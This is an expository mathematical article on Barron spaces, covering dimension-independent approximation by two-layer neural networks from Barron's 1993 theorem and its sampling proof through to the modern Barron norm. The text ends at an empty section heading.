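# Barron spaces: dimension-independent approximation by two-layer neural networks and its use in generalization and regret bounds

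## Two-layer networks and the curse of dimensionality

A Barron space is a set of functions of many variables that a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate without an exponentially large number of neurons. The statistician Andrew Barron, for whom these spaces are named, proved in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1993) that for certain functions the squared error of such a network falls at least as fast as one over the number of neurons, and that this rate does not slow as the number of inputs grows. Mathematicians later turned his condition on those functions into a function space with a norm, a number that measures how hard a function is for these networks to approximate. Theorists now use the norm to bound how much data learning algorithms need, including those that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and those that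 predict a sequence one item at a time.

### The network

A two-layer network, also known as a shallow or one-hidden-layer network, takes a list x of d numbers and computes

f_m(x) = c + a_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x + b_m).

Each of the m terms is a neuron, and m is the width of the network. Neuron j takes the sum of the inputs weighted by w_j, shifts it by a threshold b_j and applies a function σ, which is the same for every neuron. The output layer adds the m results with weights a_j. Each neuron has d + 2 adjustable parameters, so with the constant c the network has (d + 2)m + 1. A network with 10 inputs and 100 neurons has 1,201 parameters.

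The function σ must be nonlinear, because a sum of linear neurons is itself a linear function of x. Early work used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Any function with those two limits is called sigmoidal, even a sudden step. Most networks today use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(z, 0), which is zero for negative z and equal to z otherwise. With any σ, a single neuron varies only in the direction of w_j. The graph of a ReLU neuron with two inputs looks like a sheet of paper with one straight fold. A few ReLU neurons can combine to make useful shapes. For example, Wu (2023), in *Embedding Inequalities for Barron-Type Spaces*, writes the tent 1 − |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 exactly as σ(1) − σ(x) − σ(−x), with σ the ReLU.

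### Measuring the error

How closely a network approximates a target function depends on how the error is measured. The uniform distance is the largest gap between the two functions at any input. The L2 error is the root mean squared gap, averaged over a distribution μ of inputs. In *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, Hornik (1991) ties the choice to the application, using uniform distance where the network must perform well on all inputs at once and an average error where typical performance matters. The two measures can differ greatly. A network that is off by 5 on one input in ten thousand and exact everywhere else has a uniform distance of 5 and an L2 error of 0.05. Barron's theorem bounds the L2 error, so its guarantee holds only for the distribution μ. This is a difficulty in reinforcement learning, where the learner's decisions change which inputs it encounters.

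A learner also never has the target function f in hand. It has n samples and a training procedure. Let f_m be the best network of width m for f, let f_(m,n) be the network of that width that fits the n samples best, and let g be the network that training actually delivers. With ‖·‖ for the L2 size of a function, the triangle inequality gives

‖f − g‖ ≤ ‖f − f_m‖ + ‖f_m − f_(m,n)‖ + ‖f_(m,n) − g‖.

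The terms on the right are the approximation error, due to limited width; the estimation error, due to limited data; and the optimization error, due to training that stops short of the best fit. Widening the network reduces the approximation error but tends to increase the estimation error, because more parameters must be estimated from the same data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the reason for studying approximation first, which is that training cannot find a good network if none of the chosen size exists. Even if one exists, there may be no known algorithm that finds it in reasonable time.

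### Universal approximation

Theorems published between 1989 and 1993 showed that two-layer networks can in principle approximate any continuous function on a compact set. Cybenko (1989) proved in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that, for any continuous sigmoidal activation σ, two-layer networks can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube to within any tolerance ε > 0 at every point.

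His proof is by contradiction. If the networks could not get arbitrarily close to some continuous function, the Hahn–Banach and Riesz theorems would give a nonzero signed measure on the cube against which every neuron integrates to zero. As a sigmoid gets steeper, it approaches a step function, so the measure of every half-space must be zero. Sums of steps can approximate sines and cosines, so the measure's Fourier transform must also be zero, which is only possible if the measure itself is zero. The proof never constructs a network, so it doesn't show how many neurons are needed.

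*Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) reached the same conclusion with a different proof for every "squashing" function, meaning any non-decreasing function, possibly with jumps, that rises from 0 to 1. Hornik (1991) showed that σ need not be S-shaped: any bounded, nonconstant σ works for average error, and if σ is also continuous, it works for uniform distance on a closed, bounded set of inputs.

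The ReLU is unbounded, so Hornik's theorems do not cover it. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) proves that a locally bounded, piecewise continuous σ gives universal approximation if and only if σ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because neurons built from a polynomial of degree k add up to a polynomial of degree at most k, however many neurons there are. Universal approximation can also fail without the thresholds b_j. For example, with σ = sin and no thresholds, every network is an odd function and cannot closely approximate cos(x) on the interval from −1 to 1.

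The other direction of the proof contains a detail that matters for Barron's theory. For smooth σ and a single input, Leshno and colleagues take two nearly identical neurons and form the difference quotient

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h.

As h shrinks, the difference quotient [σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h tends to x·σ′(wx + b). Setting w = 0 leaves a multiple of x, and higher-order differences yield x², x³ and so on. Polynomials approximate every continuous function on a bounded interval, so the networks do too. But the output weights, 1/h and −1/h, grow without limit as the approximation improves. Cybenko's theorem likewise doesn't limit the number of neurons or the size of the weights. The Barron norm, introduced later, measures the total weight.

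Hornik and colleagues left open how fast the number of neurons must grow with the number of inputs, which they called the "scaling up" problem. Cybenko wrote at the end of his paper that he suspected most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

### The curse of dimensionality in numbers

His suspicion came from simple counting. Zhao describes the obvious way to approximate a function f on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope between -1 and 1, to within 0.1. The construction divides the interval into ten equal pieces and places a step neuron at each breakpoint, with an output weight equal to the change in f since the previous breakpoint. The network's output is then a step function that equals f at the breakpoints and differs from it by at most 0.1 in between.

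With two inputs, the same method cuts the square into 10 × 10 cells, and each cell needs its own value because the function can behave differently in each. With ten inputs, there are 10^10 (ten billion) cells. This exponential growth in d is the curse of dimensionality.

Smoother functions need fewer cells. If a function has s bounded derivatives, a polynomial fitted on a cell of side h makes an error of the order of h^s. An error of ε therefore allows cells of side ε^(1/s), and the cube holds about ε^(−d/s) of them. For ε = 0.1, and leaving constant factors aside, the counts are:

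| Inputs d | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^50 | 10^10 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 image) | 10^784 | 10^392 | 10^78 |

Two-layer networks have a similar guarantee. Wu cites a 1999 result of Allan Pinkus that for functions with s continuous derivatives, the error falls like m^(−s/d). Reaching error ε therefore again requires m on the order of ε^(−d/s).

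If anything, the table understates the difficulty. Krieg (2018), in *Uniform recovery of high-dimensional C^r-functions*, bounds the number of function values any method needs to reconstruct, to within ε, every function whose partial derivatives up to order r stay below 1. For r = 1, this number lies between (c·d/ε)^d and (C·d/ε)^d, where c and C are fixed constants. The extra factor d appears because a function of ten variables whose partial derivatives can each reach 1 may change by 1 when all ten inputs move by 0.1, so the cells have to be ten times narrower. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, (d/ε)^d is 10^20, while the table has 10^10.

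### Why smoothness alone does not help

As the right-hand column of the table suggests, one remedy is to require more derivatives as the number of inputs grows. Barron points out that with s = d/2, classical expansions in polynomials or splines reach a squared error of the order of one over the number of parameters, which matches his rate for networks. But even the coarsest refinement, two pieces per input, requires 2^d parameters, about 10^30 for a hundred inputs.

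*Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable* (Novak and Woźniakowski, 2009) shows that even infinite smoothness does not remove the curse of dimensionality. The paper considers functions on the d-dimensional unit cube with infinitely many derivatives, all at most 1 in size. A measurement is any number that depends linearly on the function, such as its value at a point or its average. For any fixed d, the best achievable error falls faster than any inverse power of the number of measurements. Yet with fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements, the worst-case error is exactly 1, the same as approximating every function by zero. For d = 100, that threshold is 2^50, about 10^15.

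The proof takes only a few steps. Take d = 4 and look at the functions

a + b(x_1 + x_2) + c(x_3 + x_4) + e(x_1 + x_2)(x_3 + x_4).

Each bracket ranges from 0 to 2. On an interval of length 2, the maximum absolute value of a straight line is at least the size of its slope, so no derivative of such a function exceeds the function's maximum in absolute value. Every function in the family therefore belongs to the class once it is scaled to a maximum of 1. The family has four free coefficients, which three linear measurements cannot determine, so for some nonzero f in the family all three measurements of both f and −f are zero. A method that uses only the measurements must return the same answer for both. Scaled to a maximum of 1, f and −f differ by 2 at the peak, so the method's error on one of them is at least 1. Each further pair of inputs doubles the number of coefficients, so with d inputs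 a method needs at least 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements to guarantee an error below 1.

Bounds on derivatives limit how sharply a function can bend, but not how many combinations of variables can matter separately, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with d. Using an average error weakens the lower bound but leaves it exponential. For the L2 version of the problem, Novak and Woźniakowski obtain a lower bound of 2^⌊d/4⌋ measurements, or about 33 million at d = 100. They also extend the lower bound from linear measurements to any summary of f that varies continuously with f. The argument does not cover fitting methods whose parameters jump when the target changes slightly, but this exception alone does not guarantee a good network.

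### What "independent of dimension" means

Suppose instead that the L2 error obeys a bound of the form C/√m, as in Barron's theorem. The exponent of m no longer depends on d, so halving the bound takes four times as many neurons for any number of inputs. Under a rate of m^(−1/d), it takes 2^d times as many, which is 1,024 times for ten inputs and about 10^30 times for a hundred. With C = 1, 100 neurons are enough for an error of 0.1. The number of parameters in such a network still grows with d, but only linearly, from 1,201 at d = 10 to 10,201 at d = 100.

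A bound described as "independent of dimension" can still have a constant C that depends on d, and Barron warned that his own constant can be exponentially large in d. The required width is (C/ε)². At d = 100 and ε = 0.1, a constant of √d = 10 requires 10,000 neurons and a constant of d requires a million, both of which are practical. A constant of 1.5^d requires about 10^37. Novak and Woźniakowski's infinitely smooth functions have a similar problem, since their rate is better than Barron's for every fixed d but useless for large d.

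The choice of error measure can also hide a factor that depends on the dimension d. Barron's bound applies to the squared error averaged over a probability distribution. Integrating the squared error over a cube of side 2 without dividing by the volume multiplies the bound by 2^d.

So a useful theorem has to control the constant as well as the exponent, and it has to assume something other than smoothness. Many functions are likely to meet such a condition. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) contrasts the result of Novak and Woźniakowski with the observation that functions from real problems often have much more structure than the worst case. An extreme example is a function of a hundred inputs that depends only on one weighted sum w·x. If that sum stays between 0 and 1 and the function's slope along it is at most 1, the staircase from the one-variable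 case still works, with about ten neurons all pointing in the direction w. Most functions of interest lie somewhere between this example and the lookup table with 10^100 entries. Cybenko asked in 1989 which properties of a function determine how many neurons it needs. Barron's 1993 paper answers a more specific version of this question, namely which functions escape the curse of dimensionality and how to tell from the function itself.

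## Barron's theorem of 1993 and its proof

Barron's condition concerns the frequencies that make up a function. Many functions of d variables are sums of waves, in the sense that

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω,

where the integral runs over all frequency vectors ω. The direction of ω is the direction in which a wave oscillates, its length |ω| is how fast it oscillates, and |f̂(ω)|, the size of the Fourier transform, is the strength of the wave. Barron multiplies each strength by the frequency and adds up the results:

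C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

This is the Fourier constant of f. A single wave cos(ω·x) has C_f = |ω|, so multiplying its frequency by q multiplies the constant by q, as in an example from Zhao. Since iω f̂(ω) is the Fourier transform of the gradient, C_f is also the integral of the magnitude of the gradient's Fourier transform. The slope of f therefore never exceeds C_f, and a function with finite C_f is continuously differentiable. However, a function can have a bounded slope and an infinite C_f. Authors place the factor 2π differently. The *Deep learning theory lecture notes* put it in the exponent and define the constant as 2π ∫ |w| |f̂(w)| dw, which is the same number.

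### The statement

Suppose that C_f is finite. Let σ be any sigmoidal function and μ any probability distribution on the ball of radius r, the set of inputs with |x| ≤ r. Barron proved that for every m there is a two-layer network f_m with m neurons such that

∫ (f(x) − f_m(x))² μ(dx) ≤ (2rC_f)²/m.

The L2 error is therefore at most 2rC_f/√m. The constant c in the network can equal f(0), and the output weights can satisfy |a_1| + … + |a_m| ≤ 2rC_f.

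The network may depend on f, m and μ, but the bound is the same for every μ. If μ gives equal weight to n training inputs, the integral is the training error, so some network of width m fits the n values with a mean squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/m. Bounding the error on new inputs requires a separate argument, which Barron gave in 1994 in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*.

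The function f only has to be defined on the ball. The constant can be computed from any extension of f to the whole space, and the extension with the smallest constant gives the best bound. Barron left open how to find that extension. As *On the ability of neural nets to express distributions* (2017) explains, any extension gives an upper bound on the smallest constant, but a lower bound is harder to prove because it must hold for every extension.

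This class of functions is large. Barron proved in the same 1993 paper that every linear approximation method suffers from the curse of dimensionality on it, a point Caragea, Petersen and Voigtlaender (2022) stress in *Neural network approximation and estimation of classifiers with classification boundary*.

### Sampling neurons at random

Half of the proof has nothing to do with Fourier transforms. Suppose that f is a weighted average of other functions,

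f = γ_1 h_1 + … + γ_N h_N,

where the weights γ_k are positive and add up to 1, and where every h_k has L2 size at most b. (This b has no connection with the thresholds b_j.) The number N may be astronomically large. The aim is to replace the N functions with only m of them.

The method is to draw m functions g_1, …, g_m at random, independently, choosing h_k with probability γ_k each time, and to take their plain average f_m. Each draw equals f on average. The error is

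f_m − f = (1/m) [(g_1 − f) + … + (g_m − f)],

and its squared size is 1/m² times the sum of all m² inner products between the brackets. For two different draws, the inner product averages to zero, because the draws are independent and each bracket has mean zero. Only the m products of a bracket with itself remain. Each has the average

E‖g − f‖² = E‖g‖² − ‖f‖² ≤ b² − ‖f‖².

Adding m of these and dividing by m² gives

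E‖f_m − f‖² ≤ (b² − ‖f‖²)/m.

If the average error over all possible draws is this small, at least one draw must have an error no larger than that. That draw is the required approximation, though the argument proves only that it exists and does not identify it.

The formula holds in a small example. Let h_1 and h_2 be orthogonal with norm 1, and let f = (h_1 + h_2)/2, so that b² = 1 and ‖f‖² = 1/2. With one draw, f_m is h_1 or h_2, and the squared error is 1/2 either way. With two draws, the squared error is 0 if the draws differ and 1/2 if they are the same. Each happens half the time, so the average is 1/4, which equals (1 − 1/2)/2.

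Barron credits the argument to Bernard Maurey, who did not publish it. Pisier published it in *Remarques sur un résultat non publié de B. Maurey* (1981). *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) presents it as an approximate form of Carathéodory's theorem. Under the exact theorem, any weighted average of points in d-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. The approximate form uses only m points, for any d, with an error of order 1/√m.

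The bound does not depend on the dimension d, as a calculation at a single input x shows. If the functions h_k take values between −b and b, then f_m(x) is an average of m independent random numbers between −b and b, with mean f(x). Its variance is at most b²/m, whatever the dimension d, so the average of this variance over the distribution μ is also at most b²/m. Similarly, a random sample of 1,000 people gives an opinion poll about the same margin of error in a city as in a large country. A function may still consist of exponentially many waves, as long as their total weight is limited.

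Barron extended the theorem to inputs x in an infinite-dimensional space, such as signals recorded continuously over time. Its statement and the constant 2rC_f stay the same, but the input weights w_j become signals too.

### From waves to sigmoids

For a neural network, the functions in the average must be neurons. Barron shows that f(x) − f(0) is an average, or a limit of averages, of sigmoidal neurons with output weights at most 2rC_f in absolute value. His proof goes through cosines and then step functions.

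**Cosines.** Write the Fourier transform as a strength and a phase, f̂(ω) = |f̂(ω)| e^(iθ(ω)). Since f is real, only the real part of the integral matters, and

f(x) − f(0) = ∫ [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)] |f̂(ω)| dω.

Multiplying and dividing by |ω| and by C_f turns this into

f(x) − f(0) = ∫ g_ω(x) p(ω) dω, with p(ω) = |ω| |f̂(ω)| / C_f and g_ω(x) = (C_f/|ω|) [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)].

The function p is nonnegative and integrates to 1 by the definition of C_f, so it is a probability density, and the formula gives f(x) − f(0) as the average of g_ω over frequencies ω drawn from p. A cosine has slope at most 1, so the bracket is at most |ω·x| ≤ r|ω| in absolute value, and therefore |g_ω(x)| ≤ rC_f on the ball. Without the subtraction of f(0), dividing by |ω| would make the functions arbitrarily large at low frequencies.

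The sampling argument already applies here and gives a network of m cosine neurons with an L2 error of at most rC_f/√m. Jones (1992), in *A Simple Lemma on Greedy Approximation in Hilbert Space*, had proved a similar bound for sinusoids, assuming instead that the total strength ∫ |f̂(ω)| dω is finite. Jones's condition is less strict than Barron's about high frequencies but stricter about low ones.

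**Steps.** The function g_ω varies only in the direction of ω. It depends on x through the single number z = ω·x/|ω|, which lies between −r and r. Call it G(z). It starts from G(0) = 0 and its slope is at most C_f in absolute value. The *Deep learning theory lecture notes* write such a function exactly in terms of steps. For z between −r and r,

G(z) = ∫_0^r G′(t) · 1[z ≥ t] dt − ∫_(−r)^0 G′(t) · 1[z ≤ t] dt,

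where 1[z ≥ t] is 1 if z ≥ t and 0 otherwise. For positive z, the formula just adds up the slope from 0 to z. For negative z, it does the same in the other direction, with steps that face the other way. Each integral has total weight at most rC_f, so the steps have total weight at most 2rC_f. Barron's original version uses finer and finer staircases instead of an exact integral and arrives at the same total.

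As k grows, the sigmoid σ(k(z − t)) approaches the step 1[z ≥ t] at every input except possibly those with z = t. In any one direction, μ gives those inputs positive probability for at most countably many values of t. The staircases can use other values of t, so the L2 distance between sigmoid and step goes to zero.

On the ball, f − f(0) is a limit of averages of neurons of size at most b = 2rC_f, and the sampling argument bounds the squared error by just under (2rC_f)²/m. The variance formula subtracts ‖f − f(0)‖², which leaves room for the small errors made in taking limits. Every neuron in the sampled network can have output weight ±2rC_f/m, so the absolute output weights sum to 2rC_f however small the error becomes. The universal approximation theorems put no limit on this sum.

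In a note added before publication, Barron halves the constant, so the bound becomes rC_f/√m. Subtracting 1/2 from a sigmoid with values between 0 and 1 halves the bound on its absolute value, and changing the constant c in the network compensates for the shift. Most later work quotes the version with the factor 2, and the numerical examples below also use it.

The input weights are another matter, since the proof lets the sigmoids become arbitrarily steep. Barron treats this separately. Scale each neuron so that z runs from −1 to 1, and let τ be the largest steepness allowed. For the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the bound becomes

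2rC_f [1/√m + (1 + 2 ln τ)/τ].

A steepness of τ = √m · ln m is enough to keep the rate 1/√m. With 40,000 neurons, τ is about 2,100 and the bracket is about 2.5/√m, so limiting the steepness makes the error bound about 2.5 times as large.

### Adding one neuron at a time

The sampling argument does not identify the m good neurons. Jones's 1992 paper gives a procedure that builds the network step by step. It begins with the best single neuron. At each later step it forms

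f_m = αf_(m−1) + (1 − α)g

and chooses the new neuron g and the mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, so as to bring f_m as close to f as possible. The input weights and thresholds of earlier neurons never change, and their output weights all shrink by the factor α. *Rates of Convex Approximation* describes such a sequence as adding one neuron at a time to reduce the remaining error.

The proof reuses the sampling idea. Let E be the squared error before the step, and let B = b² − ‖f‖², where f again stands for the function that the average represents. If g were a random draw from the average that represents f, the squared error after the step would average at most

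α²E + (1 − α)²B,

because the cross term vanishes as before. The best g does at least as well as a random one. The choice α = B/(B + E) makes the expression equal to EB/(E + B), whose reciprocal is 1/E + 1/B. So each new neuron raises the reciprocal of the squared error by at least 1/B. After m neurons the reciprocal is at least m/B, and the squared error is at most B/m. The greedy procedure has the same guarantee as the best random draw.

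Barron tightens Jones's constant to this value and shows that the search at each step need not be exact. If a final bound of 2B/m is acceptable instead of B/m, the search at step m can miss the minimum by up to 2B/(m(m + 1)), which is about B/5,000 at the hundredth neuron. He also gives a simpler rule that picks the neuron with the largest inner product with the remaining error f − f_(m−1). With this rule, the squared error is at most (2b)²/m.

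The greedy procedure makes each search much smaller. A network with 100 inputs and 40,000 neurons has about four million parameters, but each step adjusts only the new neuron's 100 input weights and threshold, along with the output weights. Even this smaller search can have many local minima, and Barron wrote that he knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks in time polynomial in the input dimension d. Neither Jones's procedure nor Barron's removes the curse of dimensionality from the computation.

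*The Finite Neuron Method and Convergence Analysis* (2020) credits Jones with what appears to be the first asymptotic error estimate for neural networks. According to Barron's paper, he and Jones saw that Jones's theorem would cover sigmoidal networks if someone could show that the target is a limit of averages of bounded neurons, and Barron's Fourier argument shows this. *Approximation and Learning by Greedy Algorithms* (Barron, Cohen and colleagues, 2008) later improved the theory of greedy methods, and *Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm* (2021) obtained faster rates for a variant that refits all the output weights after adding each neuron.

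### A worked example: the Gaussian

Take the bell-shaped function f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2). Its Fourier transform is the density of d independent standard normal variables, (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−|ω|²/2). The constant C_f is therefore the average length of a random vector ω with such coordinates. The average length is at most the square root of the average squared length, and the average squared length is d, so

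C_f ≤ √d.

For d = 100 this is 10, and the exact average is 9.97. On the ball of radius 1, the L2 error is at most 2 · 1 · 10/√m = 20/√m. This bound equals 0.1 at m = 40,000 neurons, while the grid method needs 10^100 cells.

These are upper bounds, and the number of neurons actually needed can be far lower. On the unit ball, f lies between e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 and 1, so the constant function 0.80, which is a network with no neurons, has L2 error at most 0.20 for every μ. Barron's theorem guarantees a smaller error only above about 10,300 neurons.

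On a ball of radius 10, the bound is 200/√m, so 4 million neurons guarantee an error of at most 0.1 for every distribution μ on the ball. The number actually needed depends on μ. If μ is uniform on the ball, almost all its probability lies near the surface, because the ball is 100-dimensional, and f is practically zero there. The network that always outputs 0 then has an L2 error below 10^(−17). Other distributions are harder, such as one under which |x| is uniform between 0 and 3, where f falls from 1 to 0.01.

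The choice of domain also brings the dimension back into the bound. A vector of d inputs, each of typical size 1, has length about √d, so a ball that contains such data needs a radius of about √d. For the Gaussian, the L2 bound is then 2d/√m, and the number of neurons needed for a given error grows like d². *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) gives the bound as 2C_f/√m, which doesn't show the radius because it is the case r = 1.

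For other domains, Barron replaces r|ω| with the largest value of |ω·x| on the domain. On the cube [−1, 1]^d, this is the sum of the absolute values of ω's coordinates. For the Gaussian with d = 100, the constant becomes 100 · √(2/π) ≈ 80, and about 2.5 million neurons suffice for an error of 0.1. Enclosing the cube in a ball of radius 10 would give a weaker bound of 4 million.

A Gaussian's constant need not grow with the number of inputs. For exp(−(λ_1x_1² + … + λ_dx_d²)/2) with positive λ_i, the same calculation gives C_f ≤ √(λ_1 + … + λ_d), which is at most 1 for any d if the λ_i add up to 1. Barron's infinite-dimensional example is of this kind. It is a Gaussian function of a continuous signal with C_f ≤ 1, so the squared error on the unit ball of signals is at most 4/m.

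### Functions with moderate and with exponential constants

The Gaussian is a positive definite function, meaning a sum of waves whose strengths are all positive and whose phases are all zero. For any such function with two continuous derivatives, Barron bounds C_f using only the function's behavior at the origin, showing that C_f is at most √(−f(0) · ∇²f(0)), where ∇²f is the sum of the d second derivatives. Since ∇²f(0) has d terms, a constant of order √d is plausible for this family.

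A function that varies in only one direction, g(a·x) with |a| = 1, has the same constant as the one-variable function g in every dimension d. A linear function a·x is unbounded on the whole space, so the theorem is applied to an extension that equals a·x on the ball and levels off far from it. With the best such extension, the quantity rC_f in the theorem is at most |a|r.

The following rules cover functions built from these. Shifting a function leaves C_f unchanged, and replacing f(x) with f(sx) multiplies C_f by |s|. The constant of a weighted sum is at most the sum of the constants, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For products, the bound also uses the total strength A_f = ∫ |f̂(ω)| dω. The total strength of fg is at most A_f A_g, and its Fourier constant is at most A_f C_g + A_g C_f. Barron expected functions in engineering and science to arise by such steps often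 enough to make his class useful.

For inputs that are all 0 or 1, a decision tree with N nodes has a constant of at most πdN, and the function that compares two d-bit integers has a constant of at most 2πd(d + 1). Both bounds are polynomial in d but can still be large. For two 8-bit numbers, the second bound is about 452, and with that value the theorem guarantees an error of 0.1 with 82 million neurons. A single step neuron computes the comparison exactly by weighting each bit by its place value and checking the sign of the difference.

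The majority function, which is 1 when at least half the inputs are 1, shows how much the constant depends on the extension to real inputs. Barron notes that the function's total Fourier strength on binary inputs grows faster than any polynomial in d, although a simple network computes it. But binary inputs always sum to a whole number, so a smooth ramp in x_1 + … + x_d agrees with majority on every binary input if it rises from 0 to 1 between the last whole number below d/2 and the next one. The ramp varies in only one direction, and its constant is a fixed multiple of d.

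Constants that grow exponentially in d also arise easily. Barron's main example is the class of radial functions, which depend on x only through its length |x|. Their Fourier transforms are also radial, and the integral for C_f contains the factor |ω|^d, which typically makes C_f exponentially large in d. The Gaussian is an exception. Barron suggests giving the network the squares of the inputs as additional inputs. A radial function then varies in only one direction of the enlarged input space, and its constant reduces to a one-dimensional integral. He sees this as a justification for the common practice of including squared inputs.

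If all partial derivatives of f up to order ⌊d/2⌋ + 2 are continuous, C_f is finite on every ball, but it may not be small. Barron's bound on C_f has one term for each partial derivative of the highest order, and the number of these grows exponentially with d.

The product rule shows how a well-behaved function can have an exponential constant. The function

h(t) = (3/(2√2)) [cos t − (1/3) cos 3t]

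never exceeds 1 in absolute value, but its two waves have a total strength of √2. Take the product h(x_1) · h(x_2) · … · h(x_d). It is infinitely smooth and also stays between −1 and 1, while its total strength is (√2)^d = 2^(d/2). Every wave in the product has a frequency of at least √d, so C_f is at least √d · 2^(d/2). For d = 100 that is about 10^16, and on the unit ball Barron's bound would ask for more than 10^34 neurons to reach an error of 0.1. A better extension from the ball might lower the figure. Lecture notes from Princeton University (2018) give the general reason for calling the condition strong. A limit on the average squared size of a function limits the sum of the squares of its wave strengths, but N numbers whose squares add up to 1 can themselves add up to √N.

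The constant C_f can also be infinite for a function that a small network computes. Three ReLU neurons compute the tent 1 − |x|, but its kink at 0 means that no extension of it is continuously differentiable, so C_f is infinite. Wu (2021) uses a tent function in *The Barron space* to show that Fourier conditions of this kind are sufficient but not necessary for efficient approximation by ReLU networks.

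## From a Fourier condition to Barron space

As the tent shows, Barron's Fourier condition excludes some functions that small networks compute. His proof uses the Fourier transform only to write f as an average of neurons with limited total weight, and the sampling argument applies to any such average. Later papers therefore define Barron space as the set of functions that can be written this way. They measure a function by the total weight needed to write it, and the Fourier constant is one way to bound that weight.

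### Total weight as a norm

Věra Kůrková's 1997 variation norm is defined for any collection G of functions, such as all step neurons. The variation norm of f is the smallest number V for which f/V is a weighted average of functions in G and their negatives, or a limit of such averages. In these terms, Barron proved that f − f(0) has a variation norm of at most 2rC_f with respect to step neurons. If every function in G has L2 size at most 1, V times the average of m random draws approximates f with an error of at most V/√m.

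Francis Bach carried the idea over to ReLU networks in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2017). He considers functions of the form

f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(w, b),

where the signed measure μ gives every neuron in a bounded set a positive or negative weight, and he takes the smallest total absolute weight as the norm. Since f depends linearly on μ, fitting μ to data is a convex problem, with no local minima other than global ones. The difficulty is that μ ranges over infinitely many neurons. E and Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Representation Formulas and Pointwise Properties for Barron Functions*, write that Bach found direct optimization over μ computationally infeasible.

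E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models*, use probabilities instead of signed weights. They write a network as the plain average of its m neurons, which only rescales the output weights, and then replace the m neurons with a probability distribution ρ over all triples (a, w, b):

f(x) = E[a σ(w·x + b)], for x in the cube [0, 1]^d.

Here σ is the ReLU. The Barron norm of f is the smallest average weight with which this is possible,

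‖f‖_B = min over ρ of E[|a| (‖w‖_1 + |b|)],

where ‖w‖_1 is the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. Barron space consists of the functions with a finite Barron norm. The path norm of a finite network is the same average over the network's own neurons,

(1/m) [|a_1| (‖w_1‖_1 + |b_1|) + … + |a_m| (‖w_m‖_1 + |b_m|)],

without the factor 1/m if the network is a plain sum.

The factor ‖w‖_1 + |b| is an upper bound on the neuron's value on the cube. For other domains, Wu replaces ‖w‖_1 with the largest value of |w·x| on the domain, which for the unit ball is the Euclidean length of w. In high dimensions, this length can be much smaller than ‖w‖_1, for example ten times smaller when w has 100 equal coordinates.

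The definition takes a minimum because many distributions produce the same function. Two neurons with the same w and b and opposite output weights cancel, but both add to the path norm. E and Wojtowytsch give the example of x_1² + x_2² on the unit disk. Neurons can represent it by pointing along the two axes, along any rotated pair of axes, or evenly in all directions. The path norm of a network is therefore only an upper bound on the Barron norm of the function it computes. For the tent on the interval from −1 to 1, the network σ(1) − σ(x) − σ(−x) has three neurons that each add 1 to the path norm, so the Barron norm is at most 3.

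Because the ReLU satisfies σ(λz) = λσ(z) for positive λ, we can rescale each neuron so that ‖w‖_1 + |b| = 1 and multiply its output weight a by the old value of ‖w‖_1 + |b|. If we then draw neurons with probability proportional to |a|, we can give them all output weights of the same absolute value. For the tent, this means choosing each of the three neurons with probability 1/3 and giving them the output weights 3, −3 and −3. Every function in Barron space has such a representation, with a = ±‖f‖_B throughout. E and colleagues use this to show that averaging the squares of the weights, or taking their maximum, gives the same norm.

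### The approximation rate and its converse

The rate m^(−1/2) now takes two lines. Let g be a random neuron, with its output weight, from the equal-weight representation, and let f_m be the average of m independent draws:

f(x) = E[g(x)], with |g(x)| ≤ ‖f‖_B at every x in the cube,

so E|f_m(x) − f(x)|² ≤ ‖f‖_B²/m.

Averaging over any input distribution μ shows that some network of width m has an L2 error of at most ‖f‖_B/√m. Its path norm is ‖f‖_B, since all the sampled neurons have the same size. E and colleagues state the theorem with slightly larger bounds, 3‖f‖_B²/m on the squared error and 2‖f‖_B on the path norm, because they sample from a representation whose weights may vary and must find one draw that keeps both quantities small.

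They also prove a converse. If a sequence of networks, of any widths, converges to a continuous function f at every point of the cube, and no path norm in the sequence exceeds Q, then f lies in Barron space with norm at most Q. After rescaling, each network is an average of neurons over a probability distribution on triples with |a| ≤ Q and ‖w‖_1 + |b| ≤ 1. This set of triples is closed and bounded, so by Prokhorov's theorem a subsequence of the distributions converges to a limiting distribution. A neuron's output at a fixed x is continuous in its parameters, so the averages converge too, and the limiting distribution represents f.

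Without the bound on the path norm, any continuous function could be the limit of a sequence of networks, by universal approximation. If the limit lies outside Barron space, the path norms must grow without bound. For √x on [0, 1], they grow at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the maximum error. A network with path norm Q has slope at most Q. If it stays within ε of √x everywhere, it is at most ε at x = 0 and at least 3ε at x = 16ε², so its slope somewhere is at least 2ε/(16ε²) = 1/(8ε). An error of 0.01 therefore requires a path norm of at least 12.5, and an error of 0.001 at least 125, however many neurons the network has.

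### A union of kernel spaces

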